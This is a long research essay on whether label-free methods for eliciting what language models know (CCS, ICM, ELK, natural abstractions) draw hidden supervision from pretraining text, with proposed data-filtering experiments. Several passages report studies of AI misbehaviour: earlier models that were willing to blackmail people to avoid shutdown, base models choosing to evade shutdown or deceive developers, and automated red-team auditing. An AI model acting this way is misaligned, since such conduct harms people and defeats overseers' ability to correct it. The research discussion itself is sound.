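Christiano, Cotra and Xu look for worst cases, and reject a training method if they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails. They also find it plausible at first sight that training would produce the direct translator, since the predictor already has a model of the situation. Their argument therefore establishes a risk but not its likelihood. Simple fixes have not removed that risk. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict or depend more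 on the predictor's state. A reporter could earn this reward by using the state as a source of randomness to pick one of the scenarios that a person would consider possible.

Even a perfect direct translator would answer only in human concepts, because it fills in the variables of a human model of the world. It could report that the diamond is gone, but not a kind of danger for which people have no concept. Burns raised a related worry about knowledge with no connection to language, using the example of MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns games without words. The puzzles for grandmasters and the trained new words show that people can sometimes build such a connection afterwards. But both methods need examples, and someone or something has to pick the right ones.

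### Whether a good predictor would represent unknown truths

Burns was still optimistic that a sufficiently capable language model would represent the truth even where no person knows it. Suppose a prompt contains several questions that nobody can answer, each followed by the right answer. A good predictor that can work out the answers should answer the next question correctly too. Representing whether the text so far is true would help it do this, just as representing whether a review is positive helps to predict the rest of the review. Burns estimated about a 75 to 80% chance that this would hold, either by default or after a small change to training or prompting.

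Nobody can write that prompt without already knowing the answers, and the training text contains few passages like it. On ordinary text, a model lowers its loss by predicting what authors write. If a disease has no known cure, a likely continuation of "The cure for this disease is" would be "still being researched". A model that had worked out a cure would probably still lower its loss by predicting that continuation.

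This objection is weaker for text whose content depends on facts rather than opinions, such as published measurements or next year's news. Training a model to predict such text rewards it for being right about the world, which may be why models predicted neuroscience results better than neuroscientists did. Burns's argument is therefore most convincing for facts that leave traces in records, and much less convincing for moral questions, where future text will contain only more opinions.

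### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth's hypothesis of natural abstractions is more optimistic about concepts themselves. It holds that many different minds in the same environment will arrive at roughly the same concepts, because the environment favours some ways of summarising it over others. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a version of this. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables, which the researchers call latents. Alice's variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

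- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ). Once Λ is known, neither observation gives any further information about the other.
- Redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) ≈ 0 and H(Λ | X₂) ≈ 0. Here H is the uncertainty that remains about Λ, so either observation alone is enough to work it out.

Temperature is their standard example. Two distant parts of a gas at equilibrium have the same temperature, so measuring either part gives the temperature of both. Once the temperature is known, the detailed motion in one part doesn't help predict the motion in the other.

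If Alice's variable Λ meets both conditions, and Bob's variable also accounts for everything that links X₁ and X₂, then Bob's variable determines Λ. This is because Λ can be worked out from either observation, so it is something they have in common, and Bob's variable must capture everything they have in common. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no weaker condition gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could always use X₁ itself as his variable, which wouldn't determine Λ if Λ couldn't be worked out from X₁.

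Redundancy often holds for large collections of observations even when it fails for single ones. If a coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, two flips match only 67% of the time, so one flip is a poor guide to which side the coin favours. Two batches of 1,000 flips have the same majority about 98% of the time. Accounts of harassment may be similar. One account might seem to describe only an unpleasant professor, while the pattern would be clear from either half of a large archive. That would explain why the women recognised the pattern only when they compared stories, and it suggests that a model trained on a large archive could have learned it.

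The theorem requires the two agents to make the same predictions about the observations, but a superhuman model is interesting because it predicts better than we do. The agents must also divide the world into observations in the same way, and Wentworth and Lorell point out that a natural latent does not always exist. Even when the theorem applies, it guarantees only that one agent's concept is a function of the other agent's variables. That function could be extremely complicated, and a label-free method might never find it.

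### Whether different models converge

If natural abstractions exist, networks trained on different data should come to organise the world in similar ways. Huh and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that they do, and that the shared endpoint is a statistical model of reality. They give three reasons: fewer solutions remain as a model has to perform more tasks, larger models are better at finding the best solution, and training favours simple solutions. They also prove convergence for an idealised world in which every event produces exactly one picture and exactly one caption. Certain models then learn to make

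similarity(a, b) = log [P(a | b) / P(a)]

up to a constant, where P(a | b) is the probability of observing a close to b in time. Two pictures occur together exactly as often as their captions, so a model of pictures and a model of text learn the same similarities. Colours provide some support, because models trained on text arrange them much as human vision does.

Real captions leave things out, an objection that Huh and colleagues discuss. One reviewer gave the example "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to convey in a photograph. Huh and colleagues also suggest that models may become human-like partly because researchers want them to.

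To measure convergence, they took an image and its caption, found the ten nearest neighbours of each in its own model, and counted how many neighbours matched. Agreement rose as models improved but reached only 0.16, or fewer than two matches in ten. Tests published in 2026 disagree about how much this means:

- Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, compared each score with scores for randomly mismatched pairs, since larger networks get higher scores by chance on many measures. The convergence that appeared in measures of overall structure largely disappeared, while agreement about which items are neighbours remained.
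- Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the collection in which the models look for neighbours from 1,024 items to 15 million. Agreement on the ten nearest fell from 0.135 to 0.008. For a photograph of a car, the image model might find cars in the same pose, while the language model finds captions about the same make.
- Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the ten nearest items in a larger collection are much closer together, so the test became stricter. They also show that the correction used by Gröger and colleagues can remove a real trend when it is applied to the best-matching layers, which leaves overall convergence an open question.

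A high similarity score can also reflect nothing about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights scored 0.864 on one common measure of similarity, while trained models scored 0.612. Agreement between two language models may also come from similar training text. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), related words clustered together in three of four models but synonyms did so in only one, which suggests that the models had learned which words tend to appear together.

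Koepke and colleagues found that the image and text models share broad categories but organise the details within each category differently. People have already named most broad categories, so a distinction that nobody has named is more likely to be among the details, where the evidence for convergence is weakest.

### New theorems in existing vocabulary

AI systems have nevertheless produced knowledge that no person had written down. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Lance Fortnow's post on the blog Computational Complexity, explains the result using two quantities computed from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both are sums of many such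 products, still differing only in their signs. The new proofs show that addition and multiplication alone are not enough to compute the permanent quickly, although they are enough for the determinant. It is still unknown whether some other kind of method could compute the permanent quickly.

Anthropic's proof establishes that computing the permanent of an n × n table by addition and multiplication takes at least 2^(c·(log n)^(4/3)) operations, for some constant c > 0. This eventually exceeds any polynomial n^k = 2^(k·log n), because (log n)^(4/3) grows faster than log n.

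The result is new, but the computer scientist Leslie Valiant had defined the two classes and posed the question decades earlier. Experts differ on how new the methods are. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, writes that both proofs appear to use a difficult compression step followed by diagonalization, which he calls "the oldest trick in the book". Diagonalization constructs something that differs from every item on a list. The Cambridge researcher Tom Gur considers the work far beyond the techniques mathematicians had before, according to Zhang Jiaxin (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*. Both could be right if the proofs combine old ideas in a way that nobody had managed. Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, similarly writes that another AI proof extends his own earlier work with techniques that specialists in other fields probably knew "in some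 collective fashion".

Both VP ≠ VNP proofs come with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Lean accepts a new definition only if it is built from terms that are already defined. Any new concept in such a proof is therefore like the promise in the table, unnamed at first but definable from named concepts. The proofs show that models can go well beyond what people have written while using human vocabulary. They provide little evidence about label-free elicitation, because a proof checker can identify which attempts succeed, as a label would.

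### Why values have no proof checker

Lean verifies that a proof establishes the theorem in the file. As Xinzhiyuan's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) notes, Lean does not check whether that theorem is the one people meant, so a person has to read the statement and its definitions. In mathematics, this is much less work than checking the proof by hand. Anthropic's formal proof runs to 73,000 lines, but Fortnow defines the problem in a few paragraphs, and mathematicians had agreed on those definitions long before.

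With values, the dispute is usually about the definition. A programmer could define harassment as asking a colleague for a date three times after a refusal, and software could check any record of events against that rule, but it could not check whether the rule defines harassment well. If the benefits office had a rule against paying people who left their jobs for personal reasons, a program that checked Wood's form against it would have found no error in the decision.

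Some parts of a moral question can be checked. A chemist can test whether two cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed, and a program can test a set of moral judgments for contradictions. But many sets of judgments are internally consistent and still conflict with each other, and people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about what matters.

In Fricker's example, the women found the phrase first, and the closest thing to a check came when others heard it and recognised their own experience. A model could propose new moral concepts, including ones no earlier author had used, and people could test them in the same way. But each recognition is a human judgment, so the supervision would come from people responding to the model rather than from its pretraining text.

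## Whether moving supervision into pretraining is an objection

People supplied information in all seven cases below, although in most, nobody labelled examples for the task itself. The table lists the information supplied by each route.

| Case | Training data | Task description | Rule | Choice of examples and settings | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth probes (CCS) | Text, plus labelled questions for some models | 8 to 13 prompt wordings per dataset | "Yes" and "no" cannot both be right | Equal numbers of each answer | Test labels, which also decide which group means "true" |
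| Coherent labels (ICM) | Text, mostly undisclosed | A prompt that names truth or helpfulness | Two different answers cannot both be true | The weight α | Golden or human labels |
| Chat assistant | Text, plus pairs of responses | One sentence | A and B cannot each be better | Prompts from Anthropic's own data | Anthropic's reward model |
| Bloggers' gender | Text, possibly including the blogs | Which post is more likely a man's? | A and B cannot each be the likelier one | One post by a man and one by a woman in each pair | Bloggers' own statements |
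| Random or self-generated rewards | Text, often with curated maths | Maths problems and an instruction to solve them | Agreement with the majority, or none | Length of training | Answer key |
| Weak supervision | Text, photographs or molecules | Labels from a teacher that learned from correct ones | None | A term that rewards confidence | Correct labels |
| AlphaZero | None | Win the game | The rules of chess | Board format and search settings | Matches, human formulas and grandmasters |

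AlphaZero is the only case without human-made training data. In the others, people made most of the training data, and the researchers then added very little. Weak supervision is also unusual, because information from correct labels still reaches the student through its teacher.

Every case needs some human standard for evaluation. Test scores add information to a method only when researchers use them to choose between settings, and choosing the best of k settings adds at most log₂ k bits. When Wen and colleagues ran CCS for comparison with ICM, they reported its best accuracy over layers and over both directions. If they tried all 80 layers of the larger Llama model, they chose among 160 options, which adds at most 7.3 bits per benchmark. They were stricter with ICM, adjusting α without using validation data. The 7.3 bits are far fewer than the 2,560 that the training labels for TruthfulQA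 could hold, but one bit is enough to swap the labels "true" and "false".

The choice of examples can convey more supervision. To pair a man's post with a woman's every time, Wen and colleagues had to look up the bloggers' genders. A developer with anonymous posts could not do this. If they paired posts at random, and men and women had written equal numbers, the question would have no right answer for about half the pairs.

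Pretraining does not supply everything either. *Using What You Know* compares base models with models that had further supervised training. The base models had learned enough to answer the questions but failed to use that knowledge appropriately. The supervised models had learned to align their internal representations with the prompt. A model can therefore have a concept and still not apply it when asked, so an elicitation method still has to get the model to apply it.

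### The name

The simplest objection is that "unsupervised" is the wrong word for a method that starts from trillions of tokens of human writing. Most of the researchers involved would at least partly agree. Burns distinguished a weak sense of the word from the stronger sense he cared about. A reader of his post preferred to call CCS "contrastive", because it needs examples that contrast in truth, and finding those would in general be as hard as labelling. Burns thought both words fitted. Farquhar and colleagues point out that humans also choose the prompt, which affects accuracy, and that researchers have no principled way to choose it. Wen and colleagues describe their approach as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization that ignores the weak human supervision.

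"Label-free" is a better name than "no human supervision", and adopting it changes none of the results. The old name does some harm because it suggests that a method is free of human bias and error, which is false if the relocation claim is right.

### The limits of human knowledge

A more substantial worry is that human text cannot supervise a model beyond human ability. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver (first author of the AlphaZero paper) and Richard Sutton argue that imitating people probably cannot produce superhuman intelligence in many important areas, because new theorems and inventions are not in the existing data.

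Silver and Sutton also think human raters limit how good an agent can become, because raters judge an action before seeing its consequences. An expert reading a cake recipe may reject an odd one that would have tasted good, whereas someone who eats the cake can report how it tasted. Silver and Sutton call feedback based on consequences a grounded reward. Without it, they warn, an agent becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". An agent that learned from human reasoning 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one that learned from it 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People moved from spirits to Newton's mechanics by testing their ideas against the world.

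ICM runs no such tests. If a developer pretrained a model on medical books from 1800 and ran ICM on a list of treatments, the result might be perfectly coherent labels that mark bloodletting as a recommended treatment.

But human text contains results as well as expert opinion, including case notes on patients who died after bleeding and reviews by people who ate the cake. Silver and Sutton accept that human data and experience "are not exact opposites". A model can also put together records that no single writer had combined, which is probably how models outperformed human judges at identifying bloggers' gender and predicting neuroscience results. A system that starts from human data can also go beyond it. One of Silver and Sutton's own examples is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that began with about 100,000 formal proofs by mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by working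 with a proof checker.

The objection therefore fails as a general claim about a ceiling, but it has more force against errors that most writers share. Burns and colleagues started from the problem that a model trained to imitate human text may learn common misconceptions. They did not expect larger models alone to fix this, because the fault lies in the training objective. A label-free method can have the same fault whenever the misconception is more prominent than the truth. In a comment on Wen and colleagues' forum post, Roger wrote that his excitement about ICM would depend on how it performs when a model knows very well what people want to hear and this differs from what the model believes.

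More models would not help much if they all learned from similar text. When the errors of every pair of models have correlation r, averaging n models reduces the variance of the error only as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. In the neuroscience study, the correlation between models in which items they found hard was 0.75. If their errors were correlated as strongly, a hundred models would be worth about 1.3 independent ones. A reader of a recent post by Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic and a co-author of the ICM paper, raises the same problem for automated research. Human science corrects itself partly because separate groups make different mistakes, and a field that relied on one family of models would lose that protection.

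### Judgments that nobody chose

A company that hires labellers can tell them what it means by "harmless" and record who gave each label. The judgments in pretraining text come from millions of authors who disagreed with one another and were writing for other purposes. Models wrote some of the newer text, and it may carry preferences that another company trained into its models. Nobody can list or approve the judgments a base model has absorbed.

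One answer is to write down the desired judgments. Wen and colleagues suggest repeating their chat-assistant procedure for each principle in a constitution, with people checking how the model interprets each principle.

That check could take fairly little work, because labels, unlike weights, form a list that people can read. Suppose the model misapplies a principle in 1% of its labels. A reviewer who reads 300 labels at random has a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one mistake. The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises a mistake on sight.

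Developers can also change what a model has absorbed. Leike (2026) reports in *Alignment is not solved* that simple interventions were very effective on the Claude models of 2025. Earlier models had been willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. After his team added some supervised examples, reinforcement-learning prompts and synthetic data for reward models, this type of misbehaviour fell to essentially zero. He points out that because models are this easy to steer, someone could also make a malicious version.

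Much of this evidence comes from automated auditing, in which one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the outcome. Leike calls the measure very imperfect. All three are language models, so the auditor and judge may share the blind spots of the model they examine.

Human labels are often poorly documented too, so they are less transparent than the objection implies. Written principles and spot checks are a reasonable answer on tasks where reviewers can recognise a mistake, but they help much less on tasks that reviewers cannot judge.

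### Whether success on familiar concepts carries over

Burns's main reason for wanting label-free methods was that their success on questions people can answer might be meaningful evidence that they will also work on questions people can't. Human feedback works only as far as people can judge, so its success on easy questions is poor evidence about questions people can't judge. A method that doesn't use human feedback has no obvious reason to fail on those questions.

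The relocation claim undermines this inference. If a method works because people had already applied the concept in the pretraining text, it still depends on human judgment, and the text stops providing that judgment at roughly the point where labellers can no longer provide it. The reader who wanted a test on Go-playing programs raised this concern, saying that human level can be a real boundary for language models because their pretraining text is at human level.

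More benchmarks of the usual kind would not help decide whether a method finds the truth on any question the model can answer or only where people have written about the concept. If each hypothesis gives a 90% chance of success on every benchmark, ten successes leave the odds between them unchanged, since (0.9 / 0.9)¹⁰ = 1. Most benchmarks have this weakness because someone had to know the answers to build them.

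Leike counts unsupervised elicitation among the areas of alignment research where progress is measurable, because researchers can calculate the performance gap recovered. That calculation uses performance with correct labels as its ceiling, so it measures progress only on questions whose answers are known. Even the harder tests by Canavan and colleagues do not include models that deliberately interfere with elicitation.

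This objection is stronger than the others because it concerns the tasks for which people need label-free methods. A better name, a wider range of records or a careful reviewer would not resolve it.

In an online discussion, Wen distinguishes elicitation, which gets a model to use what it already has, from scalable oversight, and argues that elicitation methods could scale to superhuman models. Wen also says that some superhuman tasks have workarounds that give objective answers. Researchers could use such tasks, including chess and formal mathematics, to test whether an elicitation method still works beyond human level. But success there would be weak evidence that the method works for judging what is "harmless" or "misleading", because nobody has a comparable workaround for those judgments.

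Leike hopes to avoid the leap. He thinks people can avoid aligning a superintelligence directly if they have a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. He thinks they would be able to understand its work. People write constantly about most of the concepts such a model needs, such as whether an experiment has a proper control. If this plan works, researchers could postpone aligning a superintelligence until they have much more help.

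Leike acknowledges a weak point in the plan. He describes automated alignment research as a "hard fuzzy task", meaning one without clear-cut answers, and reports that his team made little progress on such tasks despite devoting much of its 2025 work on scalable oversight to them. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks his team has labels for don't benefit from reasoning. He expects to avoid this problem by concentrating on research with measurable results, or by having models try many ideas and then filtering the findings.

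The reader who worried about correlated errors doubts that anyone can separate the fuzzy part of the work from the clear-cut part. Even when writing code, a model decides what to plot and which patterns to mention. The same reader thinks human data currently links clear-cut work to good judgment, for example because mathematicians explain their proofs in prose, and that this link will weaken as models go beyond what people have done.

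### Why every learner needs a prior

The case for dismissing the whole objection begins with the no free lunch theorem. As *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity…* (2023) explains, every learner is right exactly 50% of the time on examples it has not seen, averaged over all possible problems with two labels.

Suppose a teacher has marked solution A right and solution B wrong, and a program must mark C and D. C and D can be marked in four ways. Whatever the program answers, it matches one of these on both solutions, two on one solution, and one on neither, so its average accuracy across the four is 50%. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) extends the count to n examples, m of them labelled, with k possible labels. In that case, k^(n−m) complete labellings fit the training data equally well, and an algorithm that uses only those data cannot tell them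 apart.

Fine-tuning a model on 2,560 golden labels also depends on pretraining, because without some prior those labels carry no information about any other example. If dependence on a prior disqualified ICM, it would also disqualify ordinary supervised learning.

The theorem is easy to overstate. It gives every possible labelling equal weight, and almost all of them are patternless. At most 2^(1−j) of labellings can be reproduced by a program at least j bits shorter than the labelling itself, which for 20 bits is less than one in 500,000. Real problems are nothing like random draws from this set. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022) therefore reject the conclusion that all learning algorithms equally lack justification. They conclude instead that no algorithm working from data alone is universal, and they distinguish such algorithms from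 those that also take a model as input. ICM takes a base model as input, so its labels can be trusted only as far as the base model fits the task.

*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses the fit between an algorithm's assumptions and the problems it actually faces as an inner product. Yao and colleagues' ρ plays a similar role in their model of pretraining. The theorem rules out needing a prior as an objection to label-free methods, but it doesn't show that a prior learned from human text fits concepts that people have never written about.

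### What the methods were meant to avoid

Label-free methods were meant to spare people from judging work they cannot assess, not to remove people altogether. Besides the risk that people would approve false statements, Burns worried that a model trained on human feedback might state only what people can check, which would make it less useful.

Pretraining on human text is compatible with this aim. A programmer can explain in a textbook what makes code correct and still be unable to check a million lines of it. If a model learns the concept from the textbook and applies it to the million lines, people have supervised the concept without having to check the code.

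Someone who had reliable labels would presumably use them. The reader who suggested Go programs thought labels could only make a method more likely to work. That reader saw leaving them out as useful mainly as a check, because a method that performs well only with labels has probably overfitted to them. Burns largely agreed.

Supervised methods have problems as well. Farquhar and colleagues, who are among the strongest critics of CCS, point out that labels record what people know, or what they think the model knows, and that no well-defined procedure establishes what the model does know. They conclude that it is unclear whether supervised or unsupervised approaches face the harder problem.

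A developer could instead avoid human text completely. Silver's new company intends to use reinforcement learning with no pretraining and no human data, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by its investor Sequoia Capital. Such a system would get no hidden supervision from human text. It would also have no human concepts ready to elicit, so the developers would have to convey what they want entirely through rewards, or teach it our words later.

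### Text written before the model existed

Old text has one clear advantage over fresh feedback because the people who wrote it were not judging the model. When someone explained a word problem on a forum in 2010, no language model was being trained to win their approval. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting that explanation, which the model cannot change. The text still contains its writers' ordinary errors, but training on feedback can lead a model to produce the very outputs that people misjudge.

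Suppose a labeller wrongly approves 2% of bad answers, at random, and training reinforces whatever the labeller approves. If a model produces 100 different bad answers, the chance that at least one is approved and reinforced is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Learning to predict a fixed body of text does not involve this kind of search for mistakes in the supervision.

The advantage has limits. Advertisers and politicians wrote some of the older text to win approval, though from human readers. Some of the newer text comes from chat models already rewarded in training for pleasing people. The advantage also ends once a developer trains a reward model on the elicited labels, because reinforcement learning can exploit weaknesses in that model, as in any other reward model.

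## Experiments to test whether pretraining supplies the supervision

A direct way to test whether pretraining supplies the supervision is to pretrain models on different data and run the same label-free method on each. Most of the language-model studies described so far did not vary the pretraining data. Other researchers have varied it for different purposes, and their work suggests how to build the test.

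| Design | What varies | What stays fixed | What the three versions predict | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a concept's documents | Whether the corpus contains people's uses of the concept | Architecture, number of tokens, other text | Applied-concept: failure after removal. The others allow success. | Indirect evidence that the filter misses |
| Stop the corpus at a date | The cut-off date | Architecture and compute | Applied-concept: failure on concepts that people first applied later. The others allow success. | Leaked later text, and the poor quality of old text |
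| Insert an invented concept | The number and kind of documents about it | The rest of the corpus | Applied-concept: failure if no document applies it. The others allow success. | Clues in the invented word or the test items |
| Use non-human data | The source of the data | Architecture and compute | Human-data and applied-concept: failure. Pretraining: allows success. | Nobody can explain the task to a model without language |
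| Randomise labels or rewards | Whether labels or rewards carry information | The model, examples and prompt | All three allow success after pretraining and predict failure with random weights. | Training may only teach the answer format |

As before, a success where a version predicts failure refutes that version only for the concept and method tested.

### Training with labels as well

A label-free method can fail because the model never learned the concept, or because the model learned it but the method picked out a different one. To tell which, a researcher can fine-tune a second copy of the model on correct labels. This copy succeeds if the model learned the concept and fails if it didn't.

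Suppose both copies mark solutions like Maya's with 85% accuracy when the model is pretrained on the full corpus. The researcher then removes all marked homework and similar judgments from the corpus and trains a new model.

| Label-free accuracy | Labelled accuracy | What the removed text had supplied |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 85% | Nothing that the method needed |
| 50% | 85% | Prominence, since the model can learn the concept without that text but the method no longer finds it |
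| 50% | 50% | The concept itself |

The first result would count against the applied-concept version, and the other two would support it.

This control has a weakness, because labels can teach a concept as well as elicit it. After 2,000 correct labels, a model may have learned a simple concept that was absent from its pretraining data. The researcher should test several label counts, such as 16, 128 and 2,000, and include a model pretrained without the concept. If one model needs 16 labels and another needs 2,000, the first probably had the concept already.

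### Removing a concept's documents

The nearest large study, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), is about safety. It compared 6.9-billion-parameter models trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological threats. The stronger filter removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, and the total number of tokens stayed the same. The filtered models scored at about chance when they had to rate each answer separately, while their general abilities hardly changed. Their scores stayed low through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text on the removed subject. That training resembles the labelled control, although it used scientific text instead of labels.

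On the original four-option questions, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, far above the 25% expected from guessing. A label-free method could also end up choosing answers by length, so the test items must exclude such shortcuts.

The filtered models did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so a test of the relocation claim should use two prompts, one that only names the concept and one that defines it. If the method worked only with the definition, the prompt would have supplied part of the supervision. That result would still count against the applied-concept version, as in the harassment example.

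O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a few documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity. If so, the concept "harmless" would be hard to remove, since evidence of what people consider harmful appears throughout novels, news and ordinary conversation.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, changed how the corpus describes AI systems. They told 6.9-billion-parameter base models to act as an AI assistant and had them choose between two actions, one of which was misaligned (for example, avoiding shutdown or deceiving the developers). The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action. The researchers had generated synthetic documents about situations similar to those in the first set of questions, but not the second.

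| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The synthetic documents made up about 1% of the tokens, and their effect persisted after post-training. When the prompt also asked for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the post-trained models chose the misaligned action 34% of the time with unfiltered data and 9% of the time with the added documents about well-behaved AI.

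A small amount of text can therefore change a model's default answer before anyone supplies labels, as we would expect if the relocation claim is true. But Tice and colleagues measured which action the models chose and did not test whether a label-free method could find the concept of an aligned action. They also trained only one model per condition. Both teams released their models, so other researchers could run label-free and labelled training on them without paying for new pretraining.

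Indirect evidence is the main obstacle to this design. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-style models on text with and without certain grammatical patterns. One pattern was the use of words such as "anymore", which normally need a negative sentence. In models trained on 5.6 billion tokens, removing this pattern from the text lowered accuracy on it from 86% to 54%, close to chance.

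Facts were harder to remove. To remove the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, for example, the researchers deleted every sentence they found that named both places, and many that named only one. On facts with enough support in Wikipedia, accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. This average understates the filter's effect because gains offset many of the losses. The filtered model lost 261 of the roughly 660 facts that the full model knew, which implies that it gained about 158 others. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that with fewer mentions of Warsaw, the model was less likely to give it as the capital of another country.

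Models can also reconstruct a missing pattern from related ones. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study in which models trained without phrases like "a beautiful five days" still learned the construction. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) reports similar generalisation for a wide range of grammatical patterns. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) estimated which of the sentences left after filtering had most influenced the models. Removing those sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random, so a second round of filtering can remove some of the evidence that the first missed.

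Filters can also remove individual tokens, which *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found worked better than removing whole documents. This would be especially useful for testing the applied-concept version, because a researcher could delete the teacher's cross and keep the solution beside it.

### Text from before a cut-off date

Training a model on a corpus that ends in 1930 could test the earlier prediction about sexual harassment, because the concept arose later and no one in the corpus could have applied it. Every document would still be human text, so this experiment would not test the human-data version.

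Suitable models now exist. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens of text that ends in 1913.

A failure on a modern concept could simply mean that these models are weak. Luo and colleagues asked several of them about events from before their cut-offs, and required the correct year and some other correct information. The chat version of talkie succeeded on 34.5% of the events and the best version of TypewriterLM on 6.2%.

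Levine and colleagues offer a partial remedy, a "modern twin" with the same architecture and training compute but trained on web text. The twin did better on standard tests, though leaving out questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved its lead. Scanning errors may explain some of the remaining gap. In a separate experiment, models trained on machine transcriptions of old texts learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts.

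Comparing two concepts within one model would avoid much of this problem. If a label-free method found "cruelty" in talkie but not "sexual harassment", and labelled training worked for both, poor scanning would be an unlikely explanation. A researcher could also compare models with different cut-offs, choosing a concept that came into use between two of those dates. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists one such family, Ranke-4B, with cut-offs from 1913 to 1946.

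The other danger is that later text leaks into the training data. Talkie could name some laws that Franklin Roosevelt signed after 1932. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's knowledge of the 1964 Civil Rights Act to a periodical that the library had catalogued under the year it began publication. They warn that later social values could also have leaked in, and that their tests would not detect this. Leaked values would affect a test about harassment more than leaked knowledge of later events would.

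Researchers often check a cut-off by measuring whether the model assigns lower probability to descriptions of later events, but this can mislead. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a classical Chinese model with a cut-off of 1840, found that the probability also fell for later years in a model whose training data included the test text.

The old models can already do a little with practices that didn't exist when their training text was written. Levine and colleagues put some Python programs in the prompt and asked talkie to write new ones. Talkie turned a function that encodes a message into one that decodes it by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. All its correct programs were single lines or small edits of the examples, and people supplied the examples, so this is limited evidence about what a label-free method could find.

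### Data that people did not make

Several recent studies of computer-generated data appear to come close to testing the human-data version of the claim. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained language models on 164 million tokens from simulated grids of cells, then on ordinary text, code or mathematics. In each grid, a small random network sets each cell's next state from its neighbours. The first stage lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by up to about 6% and made the models learn up to 1.6 times faster. On GSM8K, the share of problems solved in at least one of 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%.

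Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, found that the benefit of training on simulations first depended heavily on the models' starting weights. They reproduced a gain of 5.4%, but it disappeared when they gave the token embeddings smaller random starting values, which helped the ordinary model more. With the best starting values for each method, the simulations still helped when 50 or 100 million tokens of language followed, but not when 1 billion did. When total compute was equal, training on simulations first never beat training on language throughout. Any comparison between corpora should therefore tune the starting weights for each one.

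The models in both studies later trained on human data, so neither study directly tests the human-data version of the claim. Non-language data can also come from people. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) uses human-composed music as well as grammars, cellular automata and protein sequences.

A stricter experiment would test the model before any language training. A researcher could show it pairs of possible next grids, one that follows the simulation's rule and one that breaks it, and run a label-free probe on its activations. The control would be a probe trained on the correct answers. Prompting methods such as ICM would not work, because the model could not understand a prompt asking which grid follows the rule.

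Some theoretical work suggests that a concept like truth could emerge without anyone judging what is true. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) trained a one-layer toy model on data in which true statements tend to occur with other true statements, and false ones with false. The model first memorised individual facts. Much later, it developed a direction in its activations that separated true statements from false ones, because this distinction improved its predictions. The data did not need to include statements about which sentences were true. If large models learn truth this way, the applied-concept version is wrong about truth, though a corpus of mostly accurate human writing could still be necessary.

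### Random labels and rewards

The earlier experiments with random labels and rewards did not control the pretraining data, so they could not show which data mattered. A researcher could test this by training one model with documents about a concept and one without them, then giving both the same prompt with the same random labels. If only the first model succeeds, the documents must have made the difference. Random labels can also help by showing a model which words to answer with, so the comparison should include a prompt that already makes the answer format clear.

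### An invented concept at four frequencies

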